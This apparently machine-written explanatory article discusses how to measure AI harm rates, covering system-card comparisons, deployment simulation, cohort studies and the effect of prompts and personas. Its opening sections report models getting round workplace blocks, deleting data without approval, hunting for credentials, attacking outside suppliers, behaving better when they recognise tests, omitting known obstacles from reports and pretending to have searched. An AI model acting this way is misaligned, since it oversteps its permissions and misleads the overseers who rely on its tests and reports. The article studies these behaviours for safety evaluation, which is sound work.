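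| Attempts to get round a warning or block at work | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work, without a confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| The same, with a confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Severe misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |

The confirmation policy is a set of instructions for when the model should stop and ask the user, such as before a purchase. It cuts Sol's rate by more than half and Astra's only slightly, so the gap between the versions depends on the instructions they are given. Users get the policy by default, so 63% is the more relevant of the two office figures.

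For the last row, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff and had each model produce the next turn. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The comparison is well matched, but the counts are small, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%. Although Astra received fewer flags overall, it received more than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

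*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the largest gains came in tests resembling a recent security incident and that the gap was much smaller in realistic settings, which the table supports. The post also suggests that Astra behaves well partly because it recognises tests. In the replayed tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test 9.6% of the time, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol.

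The order reverses on at least one test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, simulated hard hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be open by accident. Mint reports that Astra was more likely than Sol to attack outside software suppliers. Astra's rate also depended on the wording of the task. With the same weights, it misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

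More recent system cards also show mixed results. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and interprets similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. Anthropic's automated audit found Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly worse overall than Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily, but it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, so a customer worried mainly about that problem might reasonably prefer it despite its worse overall score.

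### Test runs and ordinary use

Like the error rates on OpenAI's challenge sets, Sol's 55.4% was measured on situations chosen for their difficulty, so it does not measure how often users encounter the failure.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compares the failure rates of four reasoning versions of GPT-5 on OpenAI's challenge sets with the rates that the same kind of automated grader found in real ChatGPT traffic.

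| Disallowed content | Versions | Failures on the challenge set | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | GPT-5.1 → 5.2 | 15.9% → 2.1% | 38.0 → 17.8 |
| Sexual content | GPT-5.1 → 5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| Extremism | GPT-5.2 → 5.4 | 0% → 0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Violence | GPT-5.2 → 5.4 | 9.1% → 16.9% | 11.4 → 13.7 |

For hate, both the test rate and the real rate fell, but the test overstated the improvement. For sexual content, the two rates moved in opposite directions, and for extremism, the test did not show a more than fivefold rise in the real rate. No single factor would convert test rates to real rates, because GPT-5.4's test rate was about 60 times its real rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence.

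A model may also be able to tell when it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, adjusting the mix of prompts will not recover its harm rate in real use.

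### Reweighting a test set

When the main problem with a test is its mix of requests, an analyst can standardise the results by reweighting them to match real traffic. In an invented example, Version B fails half as often as Version A on explicit requests and is otherwise identical.

| Kind of conversation | Prompts in the test | Number per 100,000 real conversations | Version A fails | Version B fails |
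|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request for self-harm methods | 500 | 10 | 20% | 10% |
| Ambiguous sign of distress | 300 | 100 | 5% | 5% |
| Everything else | 200 | 99,890 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

On the test as it stands, A fails 11.5% of the time and B 6.5%, a reduction of 43%. Weighted by real use, the failures per 100,000 conversations are:

Version A: 10 × 20% + 100 × 5% + 99,890 × 0.02% ≈ 2 + 5 + 20 = 27

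Version B: 10 × 10% + 100 × 5% + 99,890 × 0.02% ≈ 1 + 5 + 20 = 26

The real reduction is about 4%. B may still be well worth releasing, because failures on explicit requests could be the most dangerous, but the test score greatly overstates B's effect on the total.

The example also shows the method's weak point, since most of the real failures come from the last row, where the test has only 200 prompts. An analyst would probably see no failures there, and zero failures in 200 prompts is compatible with a rate as high as 1.5%, or about 1,500 failures per 100,000 conversations. The weights also don't correct the estimate if the prompts within a row are unusually hard for their kind, as they will be if the developer chose them because an earlier model failed on them.

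A better plan is to draw the test from real traffic and sample risky conversations at a higher rate than the rest, with both rates known. If the analyst samples one in ten of the conversations that a filter flags as risky and one in 1,000 of the rest, each failure in the first group counts as 10 and each failure in the second as 1,000. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare harms but have not yet built it into their method.

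Another approach is to estimate the relationship between test scores and real rates from earlier versions. Williams and colleagues did this for each kind of content by fitting a line, on logarithmic scales, to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's real rate. The prediction for violence was close, at 12.1 per 100,000 replies against an actual 13.7. The prediction for non-violent crime was 0.7 against an actual 11.4, because GPT-5.4 had made no errors on that part of the challenge set. Three earlier versions are very few points for fitting a line, and a perfect score gives little information about how far the real rate is below what the test can detect.

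### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues' main method, *deployment simulation*, starts with an unweighted random sample of recent ordinary conversations. They remove the old model's last reply from each and have the new version write another. An automated grader then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks real traffic, so anyone with access to the data can see how accurate the forecast was.

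Simulating deployment with replays comes close to meeting every condition for attributing a rate to a version. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or 6.7. The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between versions, compared with seven for the challenge sets.

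The largest forecasting error shows why the product around the model matters. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the replay software and the live product, rather than to changes in what users asked. On average, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They beat that assumption mainly where rates had changed substantially.

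Each replay covers a single reply, so it cannot show how users would respond to a new version over a long conversation, or whether they would begin to confide in it. The sample excludes business customers, file attachments and users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, which leaves some of the worst harms unmeasured.

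OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get recent private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore also tested a substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with private conversations to 2.44 with WildChat. The WildChat replays correctly identified the better of two versions 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This method can roughly estimate a rate, but it is too unreliable to rank versions with similar rates.

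When real traffic is compared before and after a release, a change in the harm rate may have causes other than the new version. Williams and colleagues followed weekly misbehaviour rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and found that the typical variation during one version's deployment was larger than the typical change from one version to the next. Users' habits shift from week to week, and OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while the weights stayed the same. The largest changes tended to come with new versions, so a tenfold jump after a release is reasonable grounds for suspecting the weights, but a 20% rise could easily have happened without a new version.

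## What can deployment cohorts show that version averages hide?

An analyst can learn whether people's risk grows the longer they use a chatbot by following a deployment cohort from the time its members start using it. A version's weekly harm rate cannot show this, because it averages over a group of users that changes from week to week.

### Following people over time

A cohort study fixes its members and its definition of harm at the start, then follows every member and counts the harms. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) outline one on chatbots and adolescent depression. It would enrol people aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis, track their chatbot use for 12 months through surveys and app logs, and count new depressive episodes. The researchers would also record each teenager's earlier mental health, social media use and friendships,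 because those prone to depression may seek out chatbots. Company logs alone would not be enough for this, and Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

Harms such as dependence have to be counted per person, because no single message or conversation contains them. For an AI agent that gathers permissions and stored notes over weeks, harms would be counted per installation.

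Short tests can mislead about harms of this kind. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to variants of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking". Participants talked to their variant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated the warm variants 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Their sadness at the end of conversations grew by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warm variants. Much of that growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. A single-session test would have overstated the warm variants' appeal and missed the growing attachment.

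Averages by version can hide harm that builds up with use. Suppose that each month a chatbot causes serious dependence in 2 per 100,000 users who have used it for less than three months and in 10 per 100,000 of the rest. While the product is growing fast and 80% of users are new, the overall rate is 3.6 per 100,000. If growth slows and only 20% are new, the rate more than doubles to 8.4, although the model's weights and the risk at each stage of use are the same. Separate rates for each cohort would show the risk rising after the third month in every one.

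### Users who leave

When people leave after being harmed, the remaining users look safe. Suppose 10,000 people start using a chatbot and 1,000 of them are vulnerable. Each month the chatbot harms 20% of the vulnerable users and 0.1% of the others, and everyone it harms leaves.

| | Users at start of month | Vulnerable users | Harmed that month | Monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 209 | 2.1% |
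| Month 6 | 9,283 | 328 | 74 | 0.8% |

The rate falls by more than half, but nobody's risk has changed. By the end of month 6 the chatbot has harmed 792 people, none of whom would appear in a survey of current users. If the developer then gave the remaining users an equally dangerous new version, its first-month rate would be about 0.7%, a third of the old version's first-month rate. A fair comparison would start new users on both versions, count everyone who started, including those who left, in the denominator, and contact those who left.

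OpenAI and MIT's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) includes three months of data on about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. This group excludes people who found voice mode upsetting and quit before becoming heavy users, so the data provide little evidence about the risk to new users.

Departures can also make a product look worse. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 108 had quit, and people who had used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to have stayed. Zhang and colleagues kept the quitters in their analysis and statistically corrected for the 743 people who did not return. They found that sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being. But they measured later use and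 later well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness may have led to the use. The correction also depends on assumptions about the people who did not return, because their later well-being was not measured.

For some outcomes, researchers know what value to record for people who leave. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an experiment on an online platform, records their time on the platform as zero. But recording their harm as zero would be a mistake, because someone who deletes an app after a crisis may still be ill.

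### Age, date and release

Suppose a developer releases a version each quarter, and each one causes the following harms per 100,000 users:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Second version | | 10 | 12 |
| Third version | | | 10 |

One explanation is that all the versions are equally safe when new and harm rises by 2 each quarter after release, perhaps because users grow more attached. Another is that worsening conditions raise harm by 2 a quarter for every version, while each new version is safer than the last by 2. Both fit every number exactly. If the first is right, the developer should worry about long use, but if the second is right, its safety work is succeeding.

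Epidemiologists call this the age, period and cohort problem. It arises because any two of the quantities determine the third:

time since release = calendar date − release date

Suppose harm depends on all three in a straight line:

harm rate = constant + a × time since release + p × calendar date + c × release date

A straight-line model of the harm rate has one slope for time since release (a), one for calendar date (p) and one for release date (c). Time since release always equals calendar date minus release date, so adding any number k to a and c and subtracting it from p leaves every prediction unchanged. Infinitely many combinations of slopes therefore fit equally well, and more data of the same kind would not help. The problem affects only straight-line trends. If harm from every version jumps in the same week, the analyst can attribute the jump to something that happened that week.

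Separating the trends requires a further assumption, such as that time since release matters only through how long each person has used the product. A developer could then start new users on the old and new versions on the same day, so that the date and length of use are equal. The assumption is weak for deliberate misuse, because people have had longer to find and share ways around the older version's safeguards.

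### Random assignment

Assigning users to versions at random makes the groups alike in health, age and purpose, apart from chance differences. The comparison is still unreliable if different kinds of people drop out of each group, or if researchers adjust for something the product itself changed.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that illustrates both problems. Participants talked to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned the mode (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and the type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), but not how long people talked beyond the minimum.

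The trial randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to a type of conversation. At equal daily use, people who used either voice ended the trial slightly less lonely than people who used text, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People assigned personal conversations ended slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but less dependent.

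The trial's best-known finding is a correlation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for later changes in their lives. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

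Even the randomised results have weaknesses. In Fang and colleagues' study, the voice groups talked for 5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text, probably because they were using voice. If longer use is harmful, comparing people at equal use leaves out the harm that voice causes by increasing use. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study, whereas 89% of participants finished Kirk and colleagues' trial. Fang and colleagues excluded anyone who skipped three days in a row, which could include people who stopped because the chatbot upset them. They also had no group without a chatbot, so the small fall in loneliness across all participants could have been seasonal.

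*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later provided something close to that missing comparison. The trial randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and participants saw more people in person. The effect was larger for people who had held their accounts longer, but did not depend on how much they used ChatGPT each day. This is consistent with a harm that builds up over months, though early adopters may differ in other ways. The researchers blocked more than thirty assistants, so the result applies to AI assistants in general, not to any particular version of ChatGPT.

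### Staged release

Developers often release a feature or version in some places before others. *Difference-in-differences* estimates the effect of the release by taking the change in the harm rate where it is live and subtracting the change where it is not. If the rate rises from 10 to 16 per 100,000 users in the first group and from 8 to 11 in the second, the estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 per 100,000 users. The groups may start at different rates, but the method assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the release.

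*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Change.org, which launched an AI writing tool in the US, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it did in Australia. The study did not measure harm, but it shows how the design works. The tool made the typical petition about 54 words (49%) longer and made petitions more alike, but did not make them more likely to attract comments or signatures. Trends in the two groups were parallel before the launch, which supports but cannot prove the key assumption that they would have stayed parallel without the tool. The researchers excluded 26 weeks of earlier testing because they did not know which users had the tool.

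A staged chatbot release could fail this test if the developer started with its most cautious customers or repaired the product between stages.

The method measures the effect of having access, which is weaker than the effect of use. Only a little over half of the petitions written with access appeared to be AI-generated. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes the reverse problem in a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which some users may have evaded through private networks. If 30% of users evade a ban that reduces everyone else's productivity by 10%, the average reduction is 7%. A study of a ban could understate a chatbot's harm for the same reason.

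### Switching back and forth

A developer can also alternate the same users between Version A and Version B each week. Each person serves as their own comparison, so lasting differences between people cancel out. The design assumes that a version's effects stop when the developer switches it off.

Suppose versions A and B alternate weekly. A causes 10 harms per 10,000 users a week and B causes 20, but half of B's extra harm appears a week late, when A is running. The weeks with A and the weeks with B would then both show 15 harms per 10,000 users, and the versions would look equally safe.

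A's effects can carry over to B through the product's memory. When B takes over a conversation, A's earlier replies are part of its input, and saved notes may influence B for months. The developer can clear this memory or leave the first days after each switch out of the analysis. People's own memories and habits are harder to clear. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who found that the prompts and working routines they had built around GPT-4o did not fit its successor. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the group that took the longer break was still less lonely two weeks after going back to AI. This result is less certain than the main one because 76% of that group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the other group.

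Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a model that could see their earlier chats. This access made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the model. Users' own memories may therefore matter more over a few weeks than the chat history a product stores. Switching users back and forth between model versions is best suited to studying harms that happen immediately, such as an agent deleting files, and poorly suited to studying dependence.

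### Sudden changes and withdrawals

When a company changes a product for everyone on the same day, researchers can compare users before and after, but they need a control group to show what would have happened without the change.

On 3 February 2023, an Italian regulator ordered Replika, an app that provides AI companions, to stop processing Italians' data. The company responded by removing erotic role play worldwide. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, examined 12,793 posts on Replika forums from January and February 2023. Posts with terms related to mental-health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 (0.13%) before the change to 63 of 9,721 (0.65%) after it. Their share of all posts rose fivefold, but their number per day rose about twentyfold because people were posting far more.

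De Freitas and colleagues compared the tone of posts after the removal with the tone in the same weeks of 2022 and after a later, less controversial update. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal, but fell by 1 point in the same weeks of 2022. The researchers did not make these comparisons for mental-health terms. The people who posted may also have changed, and the researchers acknowledge that the forum data cannot establish causation.

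If the removal did cause distress, the harm came from the change, not from either version. New Replika users would not have felt the loss, so an average over all users of the new version would understate the harm to existing ones. The company later let people who had joined before 1 February return to their old companion, in effect treating them as a separate cohort.

OpenAI's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025 was a similar event. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) examines a forum for people with AI partners using an *interrupted time series*, which fits a trend to the period before the release, then tests whether the level jumps or the slope changes. Without a control group, this method assumes that the old trend would have continued. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) looks at the first 48 hours and finds attachment language in 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English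 ones. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying users. They could choose their version again, so later comparisons lack the advantage of a forced switch.

*The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) covers many updates by linking 210,840 reviews of Character.AI to the app version available when each was posted. Ratings varied between versions, but a reviewer may not have installed the latest one, and a new app version does not always contain a new model. These studies also follow posts instead of people, so they can show that a change upset a community, but not what share of users it harmed or how long the harm lasted. Researchers could measure both with a cohort recruited before the switch.

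### When users affect each other

Parikh and colleagues note that AI can break two assumptions behind most of these designs. The first is that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. Suppose a trial gives a chatbot to half the pupils in a class, and those pupils spend less time with their friends. If loneliness rises by 4 points among the users and by 3 among those friends, the measured effect will be only 1 point. Assigning whole schools would reduce this problem, but a trial of 40 schools would then have only 40 units to compare, however many pupils took part.

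The other assumption, that everyone in a group receives the same treatment, can fail because a chatbot adapts to each user, so two people with the same chatbot can have very different experiences. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to discuss emotional topics and others to discuss politics. Those assigned emotional topics scored about 7 points higher on a 100-point scale of reliance on the model after one week, and 10 points higher after four. A trial's average effect still holds for the mix of conversations its participants had, but it may not hold for people who use the same version differently. Parikh and colleagues therefore recommend recording how intensively people use AI, what they use it for and how much they depend on it.

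### Small cohorts

Splitting users by version, starting date and type of use soon produces cohorts with too little data. Insurers have the same problem with new customers, and use *credibility weighting* to combine a group's own record with the average for all groups:

estimate = Z × cohort rate + (1 − Z) × pooled rate

Z = exposure ÷ (exposure + K)

Z runs from 0 to 1 and rises with exposure. K is the typical variation within a cohort divided by the true variation between cohorts. K is large when each cohort's rate fluctuates a lot, which keeps the estimate near the pooled rate, and small when the cohorts really differ, which gives each cohort's own record more weight.

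*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied the method to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The pooled rate is 5.59 crashes per million miles.

| City | Miles (millions) | Own rate | Z | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.455 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.394 | 6.14 |
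| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.315 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.115 | 6.12 |

For Austin, the calculation is 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59 ≈ 6.1. The weights imply that K, the mileage at which a city's own record would count for half of the estimate, is about 56 million miles.

Austin also shows the method's main danger, which is that it can hide a real difference between cities. At the pooled rate, Austin's cars would have had about 41 crashes. They had 74, far more than chance would normally produce. The formula still gives Austin's record little weight, because rates within each city varied widely between software versions and quarters. If driving in Austin really was riskier, the estimate of 6.12 leaves out most of the added risk.

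Poor exposure data may explain part of the excess. Jang estimated the total mileage for the period and divided it between the cities according to their shares of Waymo's cumulative miles through December 2025. If Austin's share was growing, its actual mileage was higher than 7.3 million and its crash rate was lower than estimated.

Some pooling across cities is unavoidable, but treating all cities as identical makes predictions worse. When Jang predicted each city's crashes from the other three, a model with a single rate did much worse than models that let the rate vary by city. Jang could learn little about versions from the data, because about 99% of the crash records had the same version label.

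Credibility weighting works best when there is no prior reason to expect a cohort to differ from the others. If a chatbot's first teenage users have a harm rate of 30 per 100,000, the pooled adult rate is 5, and the weight on the teenagers' own rate (Z) is 0.1, the estimate for the teenagers is 7.5. An insurer might accept such errors because they tend to balance out over many groups. A safety team should also look at the raw rate of 30 and, if it can, pool the teenagers with other young users.

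## When does the operator's configuration account for the harm?

An operator's configuration accounts for a harm if a different configuration, with the same model version and user, would have prevented it. Analysts can often test this directly because they can swap the system prompt in minutes, while training a new model version can take months.

A configuration can change what the model produces or what happens as a result. Suppose an agent decides to delete the wrong folder in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. If it has read-only access, nothing happens. If it has permission to delete, someone loses their work. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, but the harm rate is not. Every part of the configuration can push harm in either direction:

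| Part | How it could lower harm | How it could raise harm |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Keeps a school chatbot to maths | Tells a sales chatbot never to contradict customers |
| Persona | A tutor who reminds pupils that it is software | A devoted partner who agrees with everything |
| Tools | A search tool lets the model check a drug dose | An email account lets it send a false accusation |
| Permissions | An agent needs approval to delete anything | An agent can delete files unasked |
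| Filters | Block instructions for self-harm | Block every mention of suicide, including requests for help |
| Fine-tuning | Teaches good replies to people in crisis | Rewards flattery and weakens refusals |

The developer may never test a model that an operator has fine-tuned.

### When the safer version depends on the prompt

In an invented example, a developer replaces an old model version with a new one. Some operators use a plain prompt and others a companion persona. The table gives harms per 100,000 conversations.

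| | Plain prompt | Companion persona | Overall, if 90% of traffic is plain | Overall, if 50% is plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10 | 40 | 13 | 25 |
| New version | 5 | 60 | 10.5 | 32.5 |

The overall rates for the new version are:

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 60 = 32.5

The new version looks safer than the old one when companion apps make up 10% of traffic and more dangerous when they make up 50%. At 20%, the two versions have the same rate, 16 harms per 100,000 conversations. If companion apps grew faster than other products, the new version's rate could triple without anyone changing the weights or prompts.

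Version and configuration *interact* here: the effect of one depends on the other. The new version therefore needs a pair of rates, 5 and 60, rather than a single rate to describe its harm for these operators and their users. Standardising both versions to the same mix of configurations would give a fair comparison, but only for that mix.

Giving the percentage of harm due to the configuration is also misleading. Of the 60 harms per 100,000 conversations with the new version and the persona, a plain prompt would prevent 55 (92%) and the old version would prevent 20 (33%). These shares add up to 125% because either change would prevent some of the same harms, which are therefore counted twice. The shares of lung cancer due to smoking and to asbestos can together exceed 100% for the same reason.

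### A model that separates the causes

Given enough data, an analyst can estimate these effects with a logistic regression:

log-odds of harm = baseline + version + configuration + (version × configuration) + operator

The odds of harm are the number of harmful conversations divided by the number of harmless ones, which for rare harms is almost the same as the rate. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each term in the model corresponds to a factor that multiplies the rate. With the old version and a plain prompt as the baseline, the rate for the new version with the persona is:

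10 × 0.5 (new version) × 4 (persona) × 3 (interaction) = 60

Without the interaction, the model would predict 20. The operator term covers other differences between businesses that affect their rates, such as younger users or quicker help from staff. An operator factor of 1.5 would raise the prediction from 60 to 90.

The persona and the model version can interact on a difference scale but not on a ratio scale. If the new version's rates were 5 harms per 100,000 conversations without the persona and 20 with it, the persona would multiply harm by four in both versions, so there would be no interaction on the ratio scale. But it would add 30 harms per 100,000 conversations to the old version and only 15 to the new one, which is an interaction on the difference scale. When the persona reverses which version is safer, as in the table, the interaction appears on both scales.

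Fitting the model requires counts of harms and conversations for each combination of version, configuration and operator, with the same definition of harm throughout. It also requires a lot of traffic. With 100,000 conversations in each of the example's four cells, there would be about 10, 40, 5 and 60 harms. The interaction factor could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.95 to 9.4, so the analyst could not rule out a factor of 1 (no interaction). A million conversations per cell would narrow the range to 2.1–4.3.

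If each operator uses only one version, more traffic can't separate the version's effect from differences between operators. Suppose Operator A runs the old version and has 10 harms per 100,000 conversations, while Operator B runs the new version with the same prompt and has 30. The new version may be three times as dangerous, or B's users may be three times as vulnerable, and many combinations of the two fit equally well. Adding operators helps only if those that chose the new version resemble those that kept the old one. They may differ if, for example, a companion app keeps an older version because its users are attached to it.

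To separate the effect of the model version from that of the operator's configuration, some operators need to run both versions, ideally by assigning users to them at random for a few weeks during an upgrade. An operator that rewrites its prompt on the day it upgrades makes the two effects hard to tell apart again, because version and configuration then change together.

### Experiments with system prompts

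Researchers can avoid most of these problems by sending the same messages to the same model and changing only the configuration. The results can show how much a configuration matters and whether it matters equally for every model but, as with challenge sets, they are not harm rates for real use.

*MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tested six models under four system prompts, using 299 questions that are unsafe to answer for children. The basic prompt described the model as a teaching assistant for children. The other three progressively added that it helps 12-year-olds with maths, that it must not answer anything irrelevant, and that its replies must be safe and appropriate for a 12-year-old. The table shows the share of questions that each of four models answered instead of refusing.

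| | Basic | Maths for 12-year-olds | Nothing irrelevant | Safe and appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 43.8% | 3.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.6% | 34.1% | 12.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6% | 68.6% | 7.4% | 28.4% |
| R1 Distilled | 93.6% | 82.9% | 77.6% | 80.9% |

Adding a few sentences to the prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's rate from 95.7% to 3.0%. The models' ranking also changed. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked first of the four with the basic prompt, but behind both GPT-4o-mini and Llama when the prompt ruled out irrelevant answers.

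The last two rows show an effect of fine-tuning. R1 Distilled is Llama 3.3 70B after further training on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model. The two models answer almost the same number of questions with the basic prompt, but R1 Distilled answers ten times as many with the third prompt. The extra training removed most of the protection that the prompt gave, and a test with the basic prompt alone would have missed this. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models...*, a 2026 paper on behavioral self-awareness, covers models that became harmful after fine-tuning and were then realigned by further training, so a record that lists only "fine-tuned GPT-4o" would not identify which behaviour to expect.

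Oddly, all four models answered more questions when the prompt also told them to be safe and appropriate. This may be partly an artefact of the scoring, which counted any substantial answer as a failure, even a careful explanation suitable for a 12-year-old.

*The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (Lalwani and Salam, 2026) is the closest real counterpart to the companion example. Lalwani and Salam gave six models 80 invented messages from people with unhealthy habits, including one from a person who drank alone in a garage and wanted help hiding the bottles. With no system prompt, the models averaged about 1.44 out of 2 on four measures of safety. A prompt for a supportive, friendly companion left the average almost unchanged at 1.38, while one that called for strong validation of the user's feelings lowered it to 1.04.

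Four of the models account for nearly all of that drop, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 stayed about as safe with the validating prompt as without it. If those two did not change, the other four must have lost about 0.6 points on average. An operator who read only the overall result would overestimate the danger of this prompt with Claude and underestimate it with Grok.

Commercial companion apps also do badly, though the evidence does not isolate the effect of the persona. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports that the apps' replies to simulated users in crisis contained 1.6 to 4.8 times as many red flags as replies from general-purpose models. The apps and the general-purpose products may run on different weights, so the gap could come from the model version, the configuration or both.

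A one-sentence instruction can change a model's behaviour. In *History Anchors* (2026), models chose between four actions in each of 100 scenarios, with and without an instruction to stay consistent with earlier behaviour. The instruction raised the share of unsafe choices by 98 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 91 for Claude Opus 4.7, but only 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose unsafe actions 76% of the time even without the instruction.

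In these scenarios, the operator's configuration accounts for almost all of Sonnet 4.6's unsafe choices, whereas most of Gemini's also occur with a neutral prompt. The instruction would presumably cause much less harm after a record of good behaviour, so the result depends on the history as well as the instruction.

### Personas in long conversations

A persona's effect can fade as a conversation continues, faster in some models than in others. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, replayed 100 scripts of 100 user messages each to three models, with no persona, with a sarcastic one and with a cold one. An AI judge, calibrated against human ratings, scored each reply for harm from 1 to 7.

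Over the first third of the conversation, the sarcastic persona raised the harm score by 1.9 points for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini and by 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over the full 100 turns, the scores fell by about 1.9 points for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini and by 0.2 for Gemini. A short test would give a poor estimate of the persona's effect on long conversations with DeepSeek or GPT-4o-mini, but a fairly good one for Gemini. The scripts were fixed, so the experiment could not show how real users would respond to a persona that stayed sarcastic for hours.

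*Persistent Personas?* (2025) describes a similar convergence. At first, models with a persona complied with harmful requests more often than models without one, and also refused harmless requests more often. As the conversation went on, their compliance with harmful requests moved towards that of the models without personas.

A model's rate of harmful replies depends on which character it plays as well as how far that character is from its usual manner. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested 275 roles and measured how far each one moved a model's internal activity from its default assistant character. This distance correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52, so it explains at most about a quarter of the variation. Playing an angel or a demon moved the model about equally far, but it gave more harmful replies as the demon.

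### Experiments with tools and scaffolds

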